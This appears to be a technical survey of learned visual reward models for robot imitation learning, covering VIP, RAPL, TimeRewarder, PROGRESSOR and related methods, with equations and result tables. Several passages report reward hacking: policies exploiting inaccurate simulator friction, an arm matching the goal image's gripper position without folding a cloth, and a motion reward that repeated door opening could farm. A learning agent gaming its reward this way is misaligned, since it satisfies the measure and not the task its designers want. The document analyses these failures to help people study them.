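Moving the camera changes most of the image without changing the task. *Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether frozen encoders respond more to the viewpoint or to real changes in a scene. Each of its 1,000 questions has four images of a simulated room from different viewpoints. Three show the room unchanged, and the fourth shows it after an edit, such as moving, rotating or deleting an object. The encoder's answer was the image with the lowest average cosine similarity to the other three.

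All 17 encoders, from the CLIP, ViT and DINOv2 families, scored between 16.9% and 21.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. People scored 83.3%. When two objects had swapped places, the encoders scored 5.0% to 9.9% and people scored 97%. The two highest-scoring DINOv2 models reached only 18.4% and 18.6% overall, so better performance on the pairs that CLIP confuses didn't carry over to this test.

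The encoders probably fell below chance because Cao and colleagues included questions with unchanged views that look unusual, for example because something blocks an object. Selecting for low similarity tends to pick out those views. A robot lab with a camera on a fixed tripod would have far fewer of them. The result is more relevant to videos filmed elsewhere, where the viewpoint can differ from the robot's by as much as it does in these questions.

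Policies can be just as sensitive to camera viewpoint as image distances are. In *X-SIM*, Dan, Kedia and colleagues (2025) trained policies on simulated images and tested them on a real arm from different camera positions. A policy trained on side views scored 83.3% from the side and 23.3% from the front, while one trained on front views scored 76.7% from the front and 23.3% from the side. A policy trained on both scored 96.7% from the side, 80.0% from the front and 53.5% from a new position. These policies learned by behaviour cloning, so the drops come entirely from the policy's input. An agent that uses camera images for both its input and its reward could have trouble with both when the viewpoint changes.

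The effect of the starting layout has not been measured as cleanly. TemporalOT's success rate was close to zero when Liu and colleagues varied the starting positions, but their agents also had less practice than in earlier tests. If an object starts 10 cm to the left of where it was in the demonstration, every frame differs from the expert's until the robot moves it. If the task is to lift the object from wherever it is, the difference may never disappear, even in a perfect attempt.

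### Lighting, floor and background

A change in lighting affects the whole image, so it can move the average more than the peg does even if its effect on each patch is small. If it shifted all 196 patch vectors by $v/20$, the average would also move by $v/20$, nearly ten times as far as the peg moves it.

The clearest measurements of such changes come from adversarial imitation. Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2024), in *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning*, built a method called C-LAIfO to resist them. Its encoder isn't frozen. During practice, the method makes two altered copies of each short sequence of images, for example one brighter and one darker, and trains the encoder to minimise

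$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(z_i,z_j)/\eta}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{\cos(z_i,z_k)/\eta}}.$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the vectors of the two copies, the sum includes the copies of other sequences, and the constant $\eta$ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss is low when the two copies have vectors that are similar to each other and different from those of other sequences. A discriminator $D$ then estimates whether a pair of successive vectors came from the expert, and the agent's reward is $-\log(1-D)$.

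The encoder also learns from the critic's errors, which encourages it to keep information useful for control. Without this, the return fell from 936 to 114 in the mildest of five lighting changes.

Giammarino and colleagues compared C-LAIfO with three other adversarial methods on a simulated control task, using 100 expert videos and changing one part of the scene at a time. C-LAIfO extends one of these methods, LAIfO, by adding a contrastive loss. PatchAIL compares patches of pixels directly, and DisentanGAIL limits how much information the features carry about which environment an image came from. LAIfO and PatchAIL trained on the same altered images as C-LAIfO. The expert's return was 950.

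| Method | Light | Body | Floor | Background | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-LAIfO | 895 | 779 | 486 | 702 | 509 |
| LAIfO | 65 | 714 | 433 | 315 | 206 |
| PatchAIL | 18 | 597 | 14 | 30 | 122 |
| DisentanGAIL | 28 | 337 | 76 | 67 | 31 |

The last column isn't directly comparable with the others, because its agents had twice as much training. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 259 for C-LAIfO on the floor change. Even so, a change in lighting alone made three of the four methods fail, although two of them had seen altered brightness during training.

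C-LAIfO's success depended on choosing the right image alterations. With the second-mildest lighting change, it scored 113 with no alterations, 808 with alterations to brightness alone, and 97 with alterations to brightness, colour and geometry. Somebody therefore has to know in advance which differences don't matter. The choice also depends on the task, because an encoder trained to disregard brightness would give poor rewards for switching on a lamp.

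C-LAIfO also helped in simulated hand tasks, where the agent received a sparse task reward as well. In the conference version, Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2025) report that it achieved a return of 160 for opening a door after a colour change, compared with 96 for LAIfO and 170 for the expert. However, the 2024 version lists 96 as C-LAIfO's result, so this comparison should be treated with some caution.

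A distance reward with a frozen encoder has no comparable training step, but it needs only one video, whereas C-LAIfO used 100 expert episodes.

### Removing the hand from the picture

The embodiment gap is another large visual difference that has little to do with success. When a person gives the demonstration, a hand appears where the robot's gripper should be, so the images never match exactly even if the robot does everything right. Sermanet and colleagues' door-opening reward still worked with videos of people, although the arm started with a motion that sometimes succeeded.

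Researchers can change the images they compare rather than retrain the features (on human preferences, for example). Cui and colleagues often moved the robot arm out of the camera's view. Researchers can also find the hand or arm with a segmentation model and paint it black, but this leaves a large black shape that may never have appeared in the encoder's training images.

Chang, Prakash and Gupta (2023), in *Look Ma, No Hands!*, tested how masking hands in kitchen videos affects an off-the-shelf object detector. Blacking out the hands lowered the detector's average recall from 0.272 to 0.245. Filling in the hidden background with a generative model, a step called inpainting, gave a recall of 0.277, slightly above the original. The model can copy the background from earlier frames where the hand was elsewhere.

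They also tested inpainting for rewards. They trained a network on videos of people to predict progress from a single image, then tested it on 25 recordings of a hand-held mechanical grabber. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted progress and the true order of the frames:

| Images | Drawer | Cupboard | Fridge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0.660 | 0.558 |
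| Hand or grabber removed | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.671 | 0.605 |
| Removed, with a dot marking its position | 0.585 | 0.582 | 0.676 | 0.614 |

The green dot helps because it restores the position information lost when the hand or gripper is removed, without showing what the hand or gripper looks like. The dot marks its highest point. Without the dot, a reward computed from the inpainted images would stay flat while a gripper approached a closed drawer, because nothing else in the picture moves until the drawer begins to open. The dot's extra gain of 0.009 is small for 25 recordings. In a test on a real robot, rewards with the dot also led to the best drawer opening, although the policy only had to choose how far to extend the gripper before closing it.

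The reward came from a trained predictor, so these results don't show how much inpainting would improve a frozen distance. The inpainting model was also slow, taking 13.6 seconds per image, which would add about 28 minutes to an attempt of 125 frames.

### Rewarding the object's motion

A more thorough change is to compare the object's position and rotation instead of comparing images. Lum, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm with a four-fingered hand this way in *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap*. Their method, Human2Sim2Robot, needs one video from a camera that also records depth.

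1. A phone app scans the object and its surroundings to build a simulated copy.
2. A tracking model estimates the object's position and rotation in each frame of the human video. Another model estimates the pose of the person's hand just before the object moves.
3. The policy practises in the simulator, starting with the robot's hand in roughly the same pose, and earns reward for moving the object as the person did.
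4. The trained policy runs on the real robot without further training.

To compare two poses, the reward uses three imaginary points attached to the object, each at a distance $L$ from its centre along a different axis. If $p_i$ is where point $i$ is now and $p_i^*$ is where it was in the demonstration, the reward is

$$r_t = e^{-\alpha d}, \qquad d = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\|p_i-p_i^*\|.$$

Let $L$ be 10 cm. If an object is held 5 cm too high, each point is 5 cm off, so $d = 15$ cm. If it is in the right place but turned by 90° around one axis, two points are 14.1 cm from their targets and one is unmoved, so $d = 28.3$ cm. With $\alpha = 10$ per metre, chosen here for illustration, the reward is 0.22 for the raised object and 0.06 for the turned one, compared with 1 for a perfect match. The formula doesn't include the arm, the lighting or the wallpaper.

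The reward is now clearly lower when the robot holds an object above a container than when the object rests inside it. But if the gripper holds the object exactly where it should rest, the reward is perfect even though the robot hasn't let go. A task that requires letting go would need another reward term to encourage it.

On seven real tasks, with 10 attempts each, Human2Sim2Robot outperformed three alternatives that copied the person's hand movements. It beat direct replay by 67%, a replay adjusted to the object's starting position by 55%, and behaviour cloning from 30 demonstrations generated from the single video by 68%. None of these alternatives included training in the simulator, so the comparison tests the whole system rather than the reward alone.

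A separate simulated experiment isolates the effect of the reward better. The robot had to pick up a plate lying flat on a table, which requires first tilting it against a wall. When Lum and colleagues rewarded only closeness to the plate's final pose, the policy tried to lift the plate directly and got stuck. The same happened when they rewarded following a straight path from the first pose to the last. When they rewarded following the full recorded motion, the policy learned to tilt the plate. So even with accurate object positions, rewarding closeness to the goal can fail when the object must first move away from it. Adding a reward for following the person's hand slowed learning and didn't substantially improve the final result.

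X-Sim uses a similar reward but doesn't require the robot to keep pace with the person. It moves on to the next target pose once the object reaches the current one. It also adds a reward for bringing the gripper near the object, since a reward for object motion alone doesn't guide the gripper to it. The policy first learns in a simulator from exact object positions. X-Sim then renders the policy's successful attempts from many viewpoints and under varied lighting to train a second policy that needs only camera images.

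On five real tasks, Dan and colleagues report that X-Sim improved task progress by an average of 30% over two baselines. One baseline copied the person's hand movements relative to the object. The other learned from images with the hand and robot arm blacked out, and it rarely got beyond approaching the object. On a task of rotating and placing a letter, X-Sim reached 83.3% progress and Human2Sim2Robot 43.3%. Both methods reward object motion, so the gap is weak evidence about the choice of reward. Dan and colleagues attribute it to Human2Sim2Robot having to track the object while the real robot is moving, when small tracking errors can put the policy in situations that were not in its training.

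X-Sim also needed less recording time than behaviour cloning. With one minute of human video, it placed a mustard bottle successfully in 90% of trials, compared with 70% for cloning from 10 minutes of robot demonstrations. That minute doesn't include scanning the object and the room, or the training in simulation.

The main drawback of both methods is that they need reliable tracking. They require a 3D model of the object, and the tracker has to follow the object through the video even when a hand covers part of it. Lum and colleagues report trouble with symmetrical and reflective objects, and failures when something blocked the camera's view. Some of their policies also learned to exploit inaccurate friction in the simulator, which is a different kind of reward hacking. A robot practising in the real world would have to track the object accurately in every attempt, because any tracking error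 would directly affect its reward.

In their current form, both systems handle only rigid objects. A towel has no single position and rotation to track, and a drawer moves while the rest of its cabinet stays put. Dan and colleagues suggest that newer vision models could track how such parts move, but didn't test this.

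## Training the features or a reward head to track progress

With a frozen encoder, pretraining determines how much the arm's pose, the lighting and the peg each count towards a distance. Further training can change this balance while keeping most of what the encoder learned from its original images. Some researchers adjust the encoder so that plain distances between its vectors track progress on the task. Others add a small network, called a head, that computes a reward from the features. Both approaches need evidence of which frames are better than others, which can come from the order of frames in a video, people's comparisons between videos, or a simulator's own reward.

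### VIP: distance as time to the goal

VIP (value-implicit pre-training), the encoder from Ma and colleagues, learns from the order of frames. It assumes that people in videos work towards the last frame, so later frames are closer to success. A frame 50 steps from the end should then be farther from the goal image than one 10 steps from the end. In principle this also handles detours. If a hand has to back away from a drawer before it can reach the handle, backing away still brings it closer in time to the end of the video.

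Take a stretch of video that starts at frame $o_0$ and ends at a goal frame $g$, and write $d(o)=\|f(o)-f(g)\|_2$ for the distance from any frame to the goal. With $o$ and $o'$ as two successive frames, VIP adjusts the encoder $f$ to minimise

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\big[d(o_0)\big] + \log \mathbb E\Big[e^{\,1+\gamma d(o')-d(o)}\Big].$$

(The paper's printed formula reverses the signs of the two distances in the exponent, but its derivation and pseudocode lead to this version.)

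The first term pulls the start and the end of the video together. The exponent in the second term compares two consecutive frames and is zero when $d(o)=1+\gamma d(o')$, that is, when the earlier frame is one discounted step farther from the goal than the later one. The paper uses $\gamma=0.98$. For a frame at distance 5, the exponential is then 0.92 if the next frame is at distance 4, 2.46 if it is at 5, and 6.55 if it is at 6. The loss therefore penalizes steps away from the goal most.

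If every exponent is zero, a frame $k$ steps from the goal lies at distance

$$1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}=\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 9.1 for 10 steps and 31.8 for 50.

Ma and colleagues derived this objective from a reinforcement learning problem in which the person in the video gets a reward of −1 for every step before reaching the goal. Solving that problem directly would require the person's actions, but its dual, a second optimisation problem derived from the first, can be solved using only the frames.

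Liu and colleagues, who developed TimeRewarder, proved that the objective has no minimum. If all the distances above grow by a factor $c$, the loss on a video of $N$ steps becomes $1-c\gamma^N$, which is $1-0.36c$ for 50 steps. Training can therefore always lower the loss by spreading the encoder's vectors further apart. Scaling all the distances equally doesn't change which frames are closer to the goal, so the problem is more likely to destabilise training than to change the ranking of frames. Liu and colleagues found that runs which learned useful features ended near a scaled version of the ideal distances, but that the objective was hard to optimise reliably.

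VIP learned from about 72,000 short clips from Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of everyday activities. Any stretch of a clip could serve as a training video with its last frame as the goal, so nobody had to mark where tasks began or ended.

To test whether the pull between start and goal matters, Ma and colleagues trained another encoder only to minimise the squared error in the one-step condition. In their planning test, this encoder beat all the older encoders when the arm started near the object, but did far worse than VIP when the arm started farther away.

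They also checked whether VIP simply has better features. As inputs for behaviour cloning on 12 simulated tasks, VIP's features reached 53.6% average success, the one-step version's 51.5% and R3M's 55.9%. VIP and R3M are about equally good as inputs, so VIP's large lead over R3M as a reward must come from how it arranges its distances.

### VIP on a real arm

In Ma and colleagues' test on a real arm, where the reward only weighted recorded actions, the goal vector was the average over the last frames of a task's demonstrations. The table shows success on all four tasks, with and without the weighting:

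| Task | VIP, weighted | VIP, plain cloning | R3M, weighted | R3M, plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a drawer | 100% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Pushing a bottle | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Placing a toy melon on a plate | 60% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Folding a towel | 90% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Weighting helps even on the last three tasks, where every recording is a success, because some actions in a good demonstration matter more than others. Folding a towel depends on picking up its edge, but plain cloning gives that moment the same weight as any other. On the melon task, even the failed attempts with VIP weighting usually got hold of the melon, while failed attempts with the other methods often pushed it against the plate.

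Training VIP from scratch on the robot's own recordings led to policies that failed every trial on all four tasks, and a safety check stopped most of their movements. About 20 demonstrations are evidently too few to learn such distances without the human videos.

### When time is a bad measure of progress

Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, raise three objections to learning temporal distances from large collections of human video:

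- People pause, get distracted or do two things at once, which makes earlier frames seem farther from the goal than they are.
- The videos show mostly successes, so the encoder rarely sees what failure looks like.
- The distances have to carry over from human hands to robot grippers.

Under VIP's formula, a 30-frame pause cuts the difference reward for everything before it nearly in half. Moving from $k+1$ steps before the goal to $k$ steps reduces the ideal distance by $\gamma^k$, which is 0.67 at 20 steps from the goal. If the person then waits for 30 frames before finishing, the same movement happens 50 steps from the goal and reduces the distance by only 0.36. During the pause itself, the objective requires the distance to keep falling between almost identical images.

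Verghese and Atkeson tested VIP as a reward for reinforcement learning on a real arm. They trained a starting policy on 10 demonstrations per task, kept it fixed, and let a second policy learn corrections over 100 attempts, which took 60 to 90 minutes. They compared VIP with their own motion prediction reward. For the latter, a network learns from human videos of the task how points on the object will move next. The reward adds up the cosine similarity between each point's predicted and actual movement, counting negative values as zero. Success rates after training, averaged over three runs, were:

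| Reward | Opening a microwave | Folding a cloth | Wiping a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no further training | 45.0% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| VIP | 23.3% | 8.3% | 21.7% |
| Motion prediction | 76.7% | 73.3% | 56.7% |

Training on the VIP reward made the robot worse at all three tasks. In one run on the cloth task, the arm skipped the grasp, moved straight to the opposite corner and stopped. The goal image showed the gripper above the folded corners, so the arm had matched the gripper's position but left the cloth unfolded. In a failed attempt on the microwave, the arm missed the handle but still pulled back, and VIP gave it some reward for the movement. The motion prediction reward gave it none, because the microwave hadn't moved.

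The comparison is somewhat unfair to VIP, a general encoder that needs only a goal image, because Verghese and Atkeson trained a separate motion model for each task. The short practice time also matters. In simulation, with 300,000 steps instead of about 15,000, VIP did about as well as a hand-written reward on opening a cabinet, though it still did worse on a microwave.

The motion prediction reward might also be exploitable, because it counts backward movement as zero and so an arm could collect reward repeatedly by opening and closing the same door. A policy may not learn to do this in only a hundred attempts. The reward is also zero while the arm reaches towards an object that hasn't moved yet, so the method depends on a starting policy that can already reach the object.

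### RAPL: learning features from comparisons

Time to the goal can't express how somebody wants a task done. A robot that pushes rubbish into a bin through an area the user wanted to keep clear makes just as much progress as one that goes around it. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, therefore train the features on preferences. Their method, RAPL (representation-aligned preference-based learning), has four steps:

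1. A person ranks three videos of the task from best to worst.
2. The encoder turns each video into a sequence of vectors, and optimal transport gives a cost $D$ between any two sequences.
3. Training adjusts the encoder so that the second-best video $j$ lies closer to the best video $i$ than the worst video $k$ does. It does this by raising
$$\frac{e^{-D(i,j)}}{e^{-D(i,j)}+e^{-D(i,k)}}.$$
4. The encoder is then frozen, and the robot earns the usual optimal transport reward for matching a preferred video.

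The expression in step 3 is 0.57 when the two costs are 0.2 and 0.5, and it rises to 0.88 if training changes them to 0.1 and 2.1. In the experiments, training changed only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18, so the method mostly learned which existing features to emphasise.

In the main simulated test, a Franka arm had to push two objects to a goal area together instead of one at a time. Tian and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning, with the simulator's true state as the policy's input and ten expert demonstrations as references. RAPL reached about 70% success with 150 rankings, close to the result with the true reward, and about 45% with only 25. Transport rewards on frozen ImageNet features, R3M or a masked autoencoder stayed at about 10% or less. These baselines used the same kind of reward as RAPL, so the difference must come mainly from the features.

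A network trained to predict a reward directly from the same 150 rankings also stayed at about 10% or less and attended to irrelevant parts of the image. It improved with 300 rankings. RAPL probably needs fewer rankings because the demonstrations and the transport formula already supply much of the reward, leaving only the features to learn.

The learned features also carried over to other robot bodies. Tian and colleagues trained RAPL on videos of the Franka arm and used the unchanged reward to train a Kuka arm. The rank correlation between RAPL's reward and the true one fell from 0.59 to 0.47, but the Kuka arm still succeeded about as often as one trained on the true reward. In a simpler two-dimensional world, a long stick-shaped agent trained on rewards learned from a shorter one succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for the shorter agent. The longer stick is better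 suited to keeping objects together, and training on the shorter agent's reward evidently didn't remove that advantage.

All of these rankings came from a program that knew the true reward. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) extended the study in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, using 20 rankings from real people for each of three real tasks, such as picking up a bag of crisps by its edges without crushing them. They report that RAPL needed a fifth as much human feedback as the usual approach, a substantial reduction given that 200 rankings took about a day to collect. They used RAPL's reward to rank pairs of the policy's attempts, then trained the policy on these rankings. This gives the policy much less opportunity to exploit mistakes in the reward than repeated trial and error would.

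### What frozen features contain

RAPL changes the features, but this may not always be necessary. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, tested how well a linear readout, or probe, could predict the outcome of an attempt from frozen features. They used 1,400 successful and failed attempts from LIBERO's goal tasks, about 312,000 frames in all. For a successful attempt of length $T$, the target at frame $t$ was

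$$v_t = 0.99^{\,T-1-t},$$

which rises to 1 at the last frame. For a failed attempt it was 0 throughout. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in this target that each probe explained:

| Input to the probe | New attempts at known tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5, a vision-language-action model | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
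| Robot's joint and gripper readings | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Time elapsed | 0.03 | 0.03 |

DINOv2 and CLIP features therefore contain a good deal of information about success, although neither encoder was trained to predict it. The random projection is the right baseline because it involves no learning. It explains more than half of the variation on known tasks, and the pretrained encoders add about 0.12.

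Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of frames from the same task and time step, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the task or counting steps. Probes on Pi0.5 features put about 92% of these pairs in the right order. Zhang and colleagues didn't report this test for DINOv2 or CLIP.

They didn't test raw distances either, so their results alone can't show that a probe does better. But the results are consistent with the earlier two-room experiment, in which a linear readout worked far better than raw distances on the same features. Together, these results make it likely that some distance rewards are poor because of how the distance combines the features, and that a trained head could do better with the same encoder. Failed attempts are especially useful for training a probe because they help it pick out the features that separate a near miss from a success, which a single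 goal image can't reveal.

A probe that works well on one set of tasks may fail on another. On a second benchmark, RobotWin, probes on Pi0.5 features explained 83% to 87% of the variation on known tasks but had an $R^2$ between −0.78 and −0.93 on unseen ones, which is worse than always guessing the average.

Zhang and colleagues also used a probe to help choose actions. At each decision, they sampled 16 short action sequences from Pi0.5 and tried each one in the simulator before choosing one. Success at pushing a plate rose from 26.7% to 44.3%, compared with 33.7% for choosing among the 16 at random. Success at opening a middle drawer barely improved. They also used the simulator's reward to choose, and preferred any sequence that completed the task, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the probe.

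### TimeRewarder: predicting signed gaps in time

TimeRewarder, which Liu and colleagues used as the point of comparison when they retested TemporalOT and ORCA, trains a head to estimate how far apart two frames are. For frames $u$ and $v$ of a video with $T$ frames, the target is

$$\frac{v-u}{T-1}.$$

The target is positive if $v$ comes later and negative if it comes earlier. During practice, the reward for each step is the predicted gap between the current frame and the next, which requires no goal image.

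Three choices in the training matter:

- The network sees pairs in both orders. Backward pairs stand in for mistakes, which the expert videos don't contain. Without them, success dropped sharply on basketball and stick-push, where the reward treated failed grasps as progress.
- Pairs that are close in time come up more often, with probability proportional to one over the gap. In a 125-frame video, about 19% of the pairs are neighbours, compared with 0.8% if all gaps were equally likely.
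- The output is a set of 20 bins covering −1 to 1, and each target is split between the two nearest bins. A gap of 0.008, one frame in a 125-frame video, puts 58% of the weight on a bin at 0.05 and 42% on one at −0.05. Predicting the number directly did worse on tasks with a brief decisive moment, such as lifting the ball.

The head is a single linear layer on a CLIP encoder. Liu and colleagues trained the encoder too, so their results don't show how well a head would work with frozen CLIP features.

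With 100 expert videos for each of ten Meta-World tasks, TimeRewarder reached nearly perfect success on nine tasks within 200,000 interactions. It also beat Meta-World's hand-written reward on nine tasks. These results depended on an added signal for completing the task, worth ten times the largest learned reward seen in the first 100 attempts. Without it, the agents learned only parts of the tasks. The learned reward therefore helped agents reach success, and the added signal may have kept them from stopping just short of it.

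TimeRewarder can use human videos, but it also needs some video from the robot's own setting. On three tasks, 20 human videos alone gave low success, as did a single Meta-World demonstration. Combining them gave substantially higher success.

Like VIP, TimeRewarder works poorly when the same view appears at different stages. Suppose a hand passes the front of a drawer on its way in, four steps before the end, and again on its way out, one step before the end. If the two images look the same, the best single estimate of the time left is 2.5 steps, which is wrong both times. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the network several past frames, which would distinguish the two passes, but they didn't test this.

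### PROGRESSOR: correcting the reward during practice

A network trained only on expert videos has to extrapolate when the agent produces images unlike any in those videos. *PROGRESSOR*, by Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, addresses this by continuing to train the reward while the agent practises. Its network takes a starting frame, a current frame and a goal frame, and predicts how far the current frame is along the way from start to goal. If the start is frame 10 and the goal is frame 60, the target for frame 30 is 20/50, or 0.4.

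The output is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, so the network can express uncertainty. The reward is

$$r = \mu - 0.4\,H, \qquad H = \tfrac12\log(2\pi e\,\sigma^2),$$

which is lower for frames whose progress is hard to judge.

During practice, the network keeps learning to predict the correct progress on expert videos. On the agent's own attempts, it learns to output 0.9 times its current estimate, a correction that Ayalew and colleagues call push-back. Frames that appear only in the agent's attempts get lower and lower rewards, while training on the expert videos keeps the estimates from falling for frames that look like the expert's.

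Ayalew and colleagues trained agents on six Meta-World tasks for 1.5 million steps, using 100 expert videos per task and only the learned reward. PROGRESSOR outperformed five other methods, including ROT, on most tasks. On opening a drawer and hammering a nail, it exceeded their final returns within a tenth of the training time. Push-back helped considerably on hammering and on opening a door.

But push-back can also punish success. On the task of reaching a point, the return fell as training went on, and Ayalew and colleagues suspect that push-back was penalising behaviour that already resembled the expert's. A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the network minimises squared error, and frames at the goal, with a correct progress of 1, appear $w$ times as often in the agent's attempts as in the expert videos. The estimate then settles at

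$$\mu = \frac{1}{1+0.1\,w}.$$

That is 0.91 if they appear equally often, but 0.5 if the agent's attempts contain ten times as many. An agent that solves the task early and stays at the goal therefore lowers its reward for being there.

For a test on a real robot arm, Ayalew and colleagues trained the network on about 1.3 million frames of people working in kitchens, without adapting it to the robot. They used 20 successful and 20 failed demonstrations for each of four tasks, and they weighted the recorded actions by the reward, as Ma and colleagues did in their test. On average, PROGRESSOR gave better policies than VIP and R3M trained on the same kitchen videos, with the clearest advantage on opening a drawer and pushing a block. Some failed demonstrations came close to success, such as when the gripper missed the handle by a few centimetres, so the reward evidently separated useful actions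 from bad ones in such recordings.

### Rewarding DINO: learning from simulator rewards

In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) object to using the order of frames at all, because it ties the reward to one particular solution. If an expert moves away from a drawer before closing it, a reward based on time encourages the robot to do the same, which helps only if the detour is necessary.

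One approach trains a small reward head on a simulator's hand-written rewards. A frozen DINOv3 encoder processes images from two cameras, and the head combines the resulting features with a written description of the task. The head keeps four numbers for every image patch, so it can learn where things are, unlike a reward computed from the average over all patches.

For two frames with predicted scores $s_0$ and $s_1$, of which the first has the higher true reward, the loss is

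$$\log\big(1+e^{-(s_0-s_1)/2}\big).$$

The loss is 0.31 if the first score is higher by 2 and 1.31 if it is lower by 2. The head therefore only has to put frames in the right order, and different tasks can have rewards on different scales.

The training data contained 770 attempts at 24 tasks from Meta-World+, an updated version of Meta-World. The attempts mixed expert behaviour with random movement, so the head also learned about states that no expert would visit. On new attempts at the same tasks, the head correctly ordered more than 80% of pairs whose true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was much less accurate within random attempts, where the rewards are all low and close together, and an agent learning from scratch starts out making attempts like these.

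The head didn't transfer well to a new version of a task. Its training data included drawers opening but not closing, and its accuracy on pairs fell from 93% for opening to 51% for closing, which is about chance. Part of the drop comes from the test, because the simulator's reward for closing is nearly always zero during random movement. On expert attempts alone, the rank correlation fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72.

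Krack and colleagues then trained policies from scratch on eight tasks that had been used to train the head. The policies received the simulator's state and a reward for success, and the researchers used the head's score only as a potential for shaping. A mistake in the score should therefore only slow the agent down, although the usual guarantee for shaping doesn't strictly hold here, because two different states can produce the same images. Success alone gave too little guidance on most of the tasks, so the agent needed either this shaping or the hand-written reward. It didn't solve the assembly task with any of the rewards.

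### Data, remaining errors and strong optimisation

The methods differ most in what somebody has to collect before the robot can start practising:

| Method | Data for training the reward | Reinforcement learning test | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIP | General human videos | Simulated and real, learned reward alone | Rewarded the gripper's position over an unfolded cloth |
| RAPL | Rankings of task videos | Simulated, learned reward alone | Transport still ignores the order of frames |
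| TimeRewarder | 100 videos per task | Simulated, with a success signal | Confuses identical views at different stages |
| PROGRESSOR | 100 videos per task, plus the agent's attempts | Simulated, learned reward alone | Can penalise successful behaviour |
| Rewarding DINO | Simulator rewards for good and random attempts | Simulated, with a success signal | Poor on a new version of a known task |

VIP is the easiest to use with a single video of a drawer, since its encoder is already trained and the video's last frame can serve as the goal. However, it also has the clearest failures in practice. RAPL needs people to rank a variety of attempts, including bad ones. Rewarding DINO needs a hand-written reward, which imitation from video was supposed to avoid, so it best suits somebody who can write rewards in a simulator and wants to use them where only cameras are available.

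Most of these experiments let an agent search for high rewards, which is a harder test than weighting recorded actions. But only Ma and colleagues' planning test, which VIP passed, made the search stronger while keeping the reward the same. That test used a simulated kitchen, and VIP failed when Verghese and Atkeson later used it on a real robot arm. The TimeRewarder and Rewarding DINO experiments included success signals, so it is hard to tell whether an agent would have exploited the rewards without them. PROGRESSOR ran longest without such a signal, but its reward changed throughout, so its results don't show how well a fixed trained reward would hold up over 1.5 million steps of practice.
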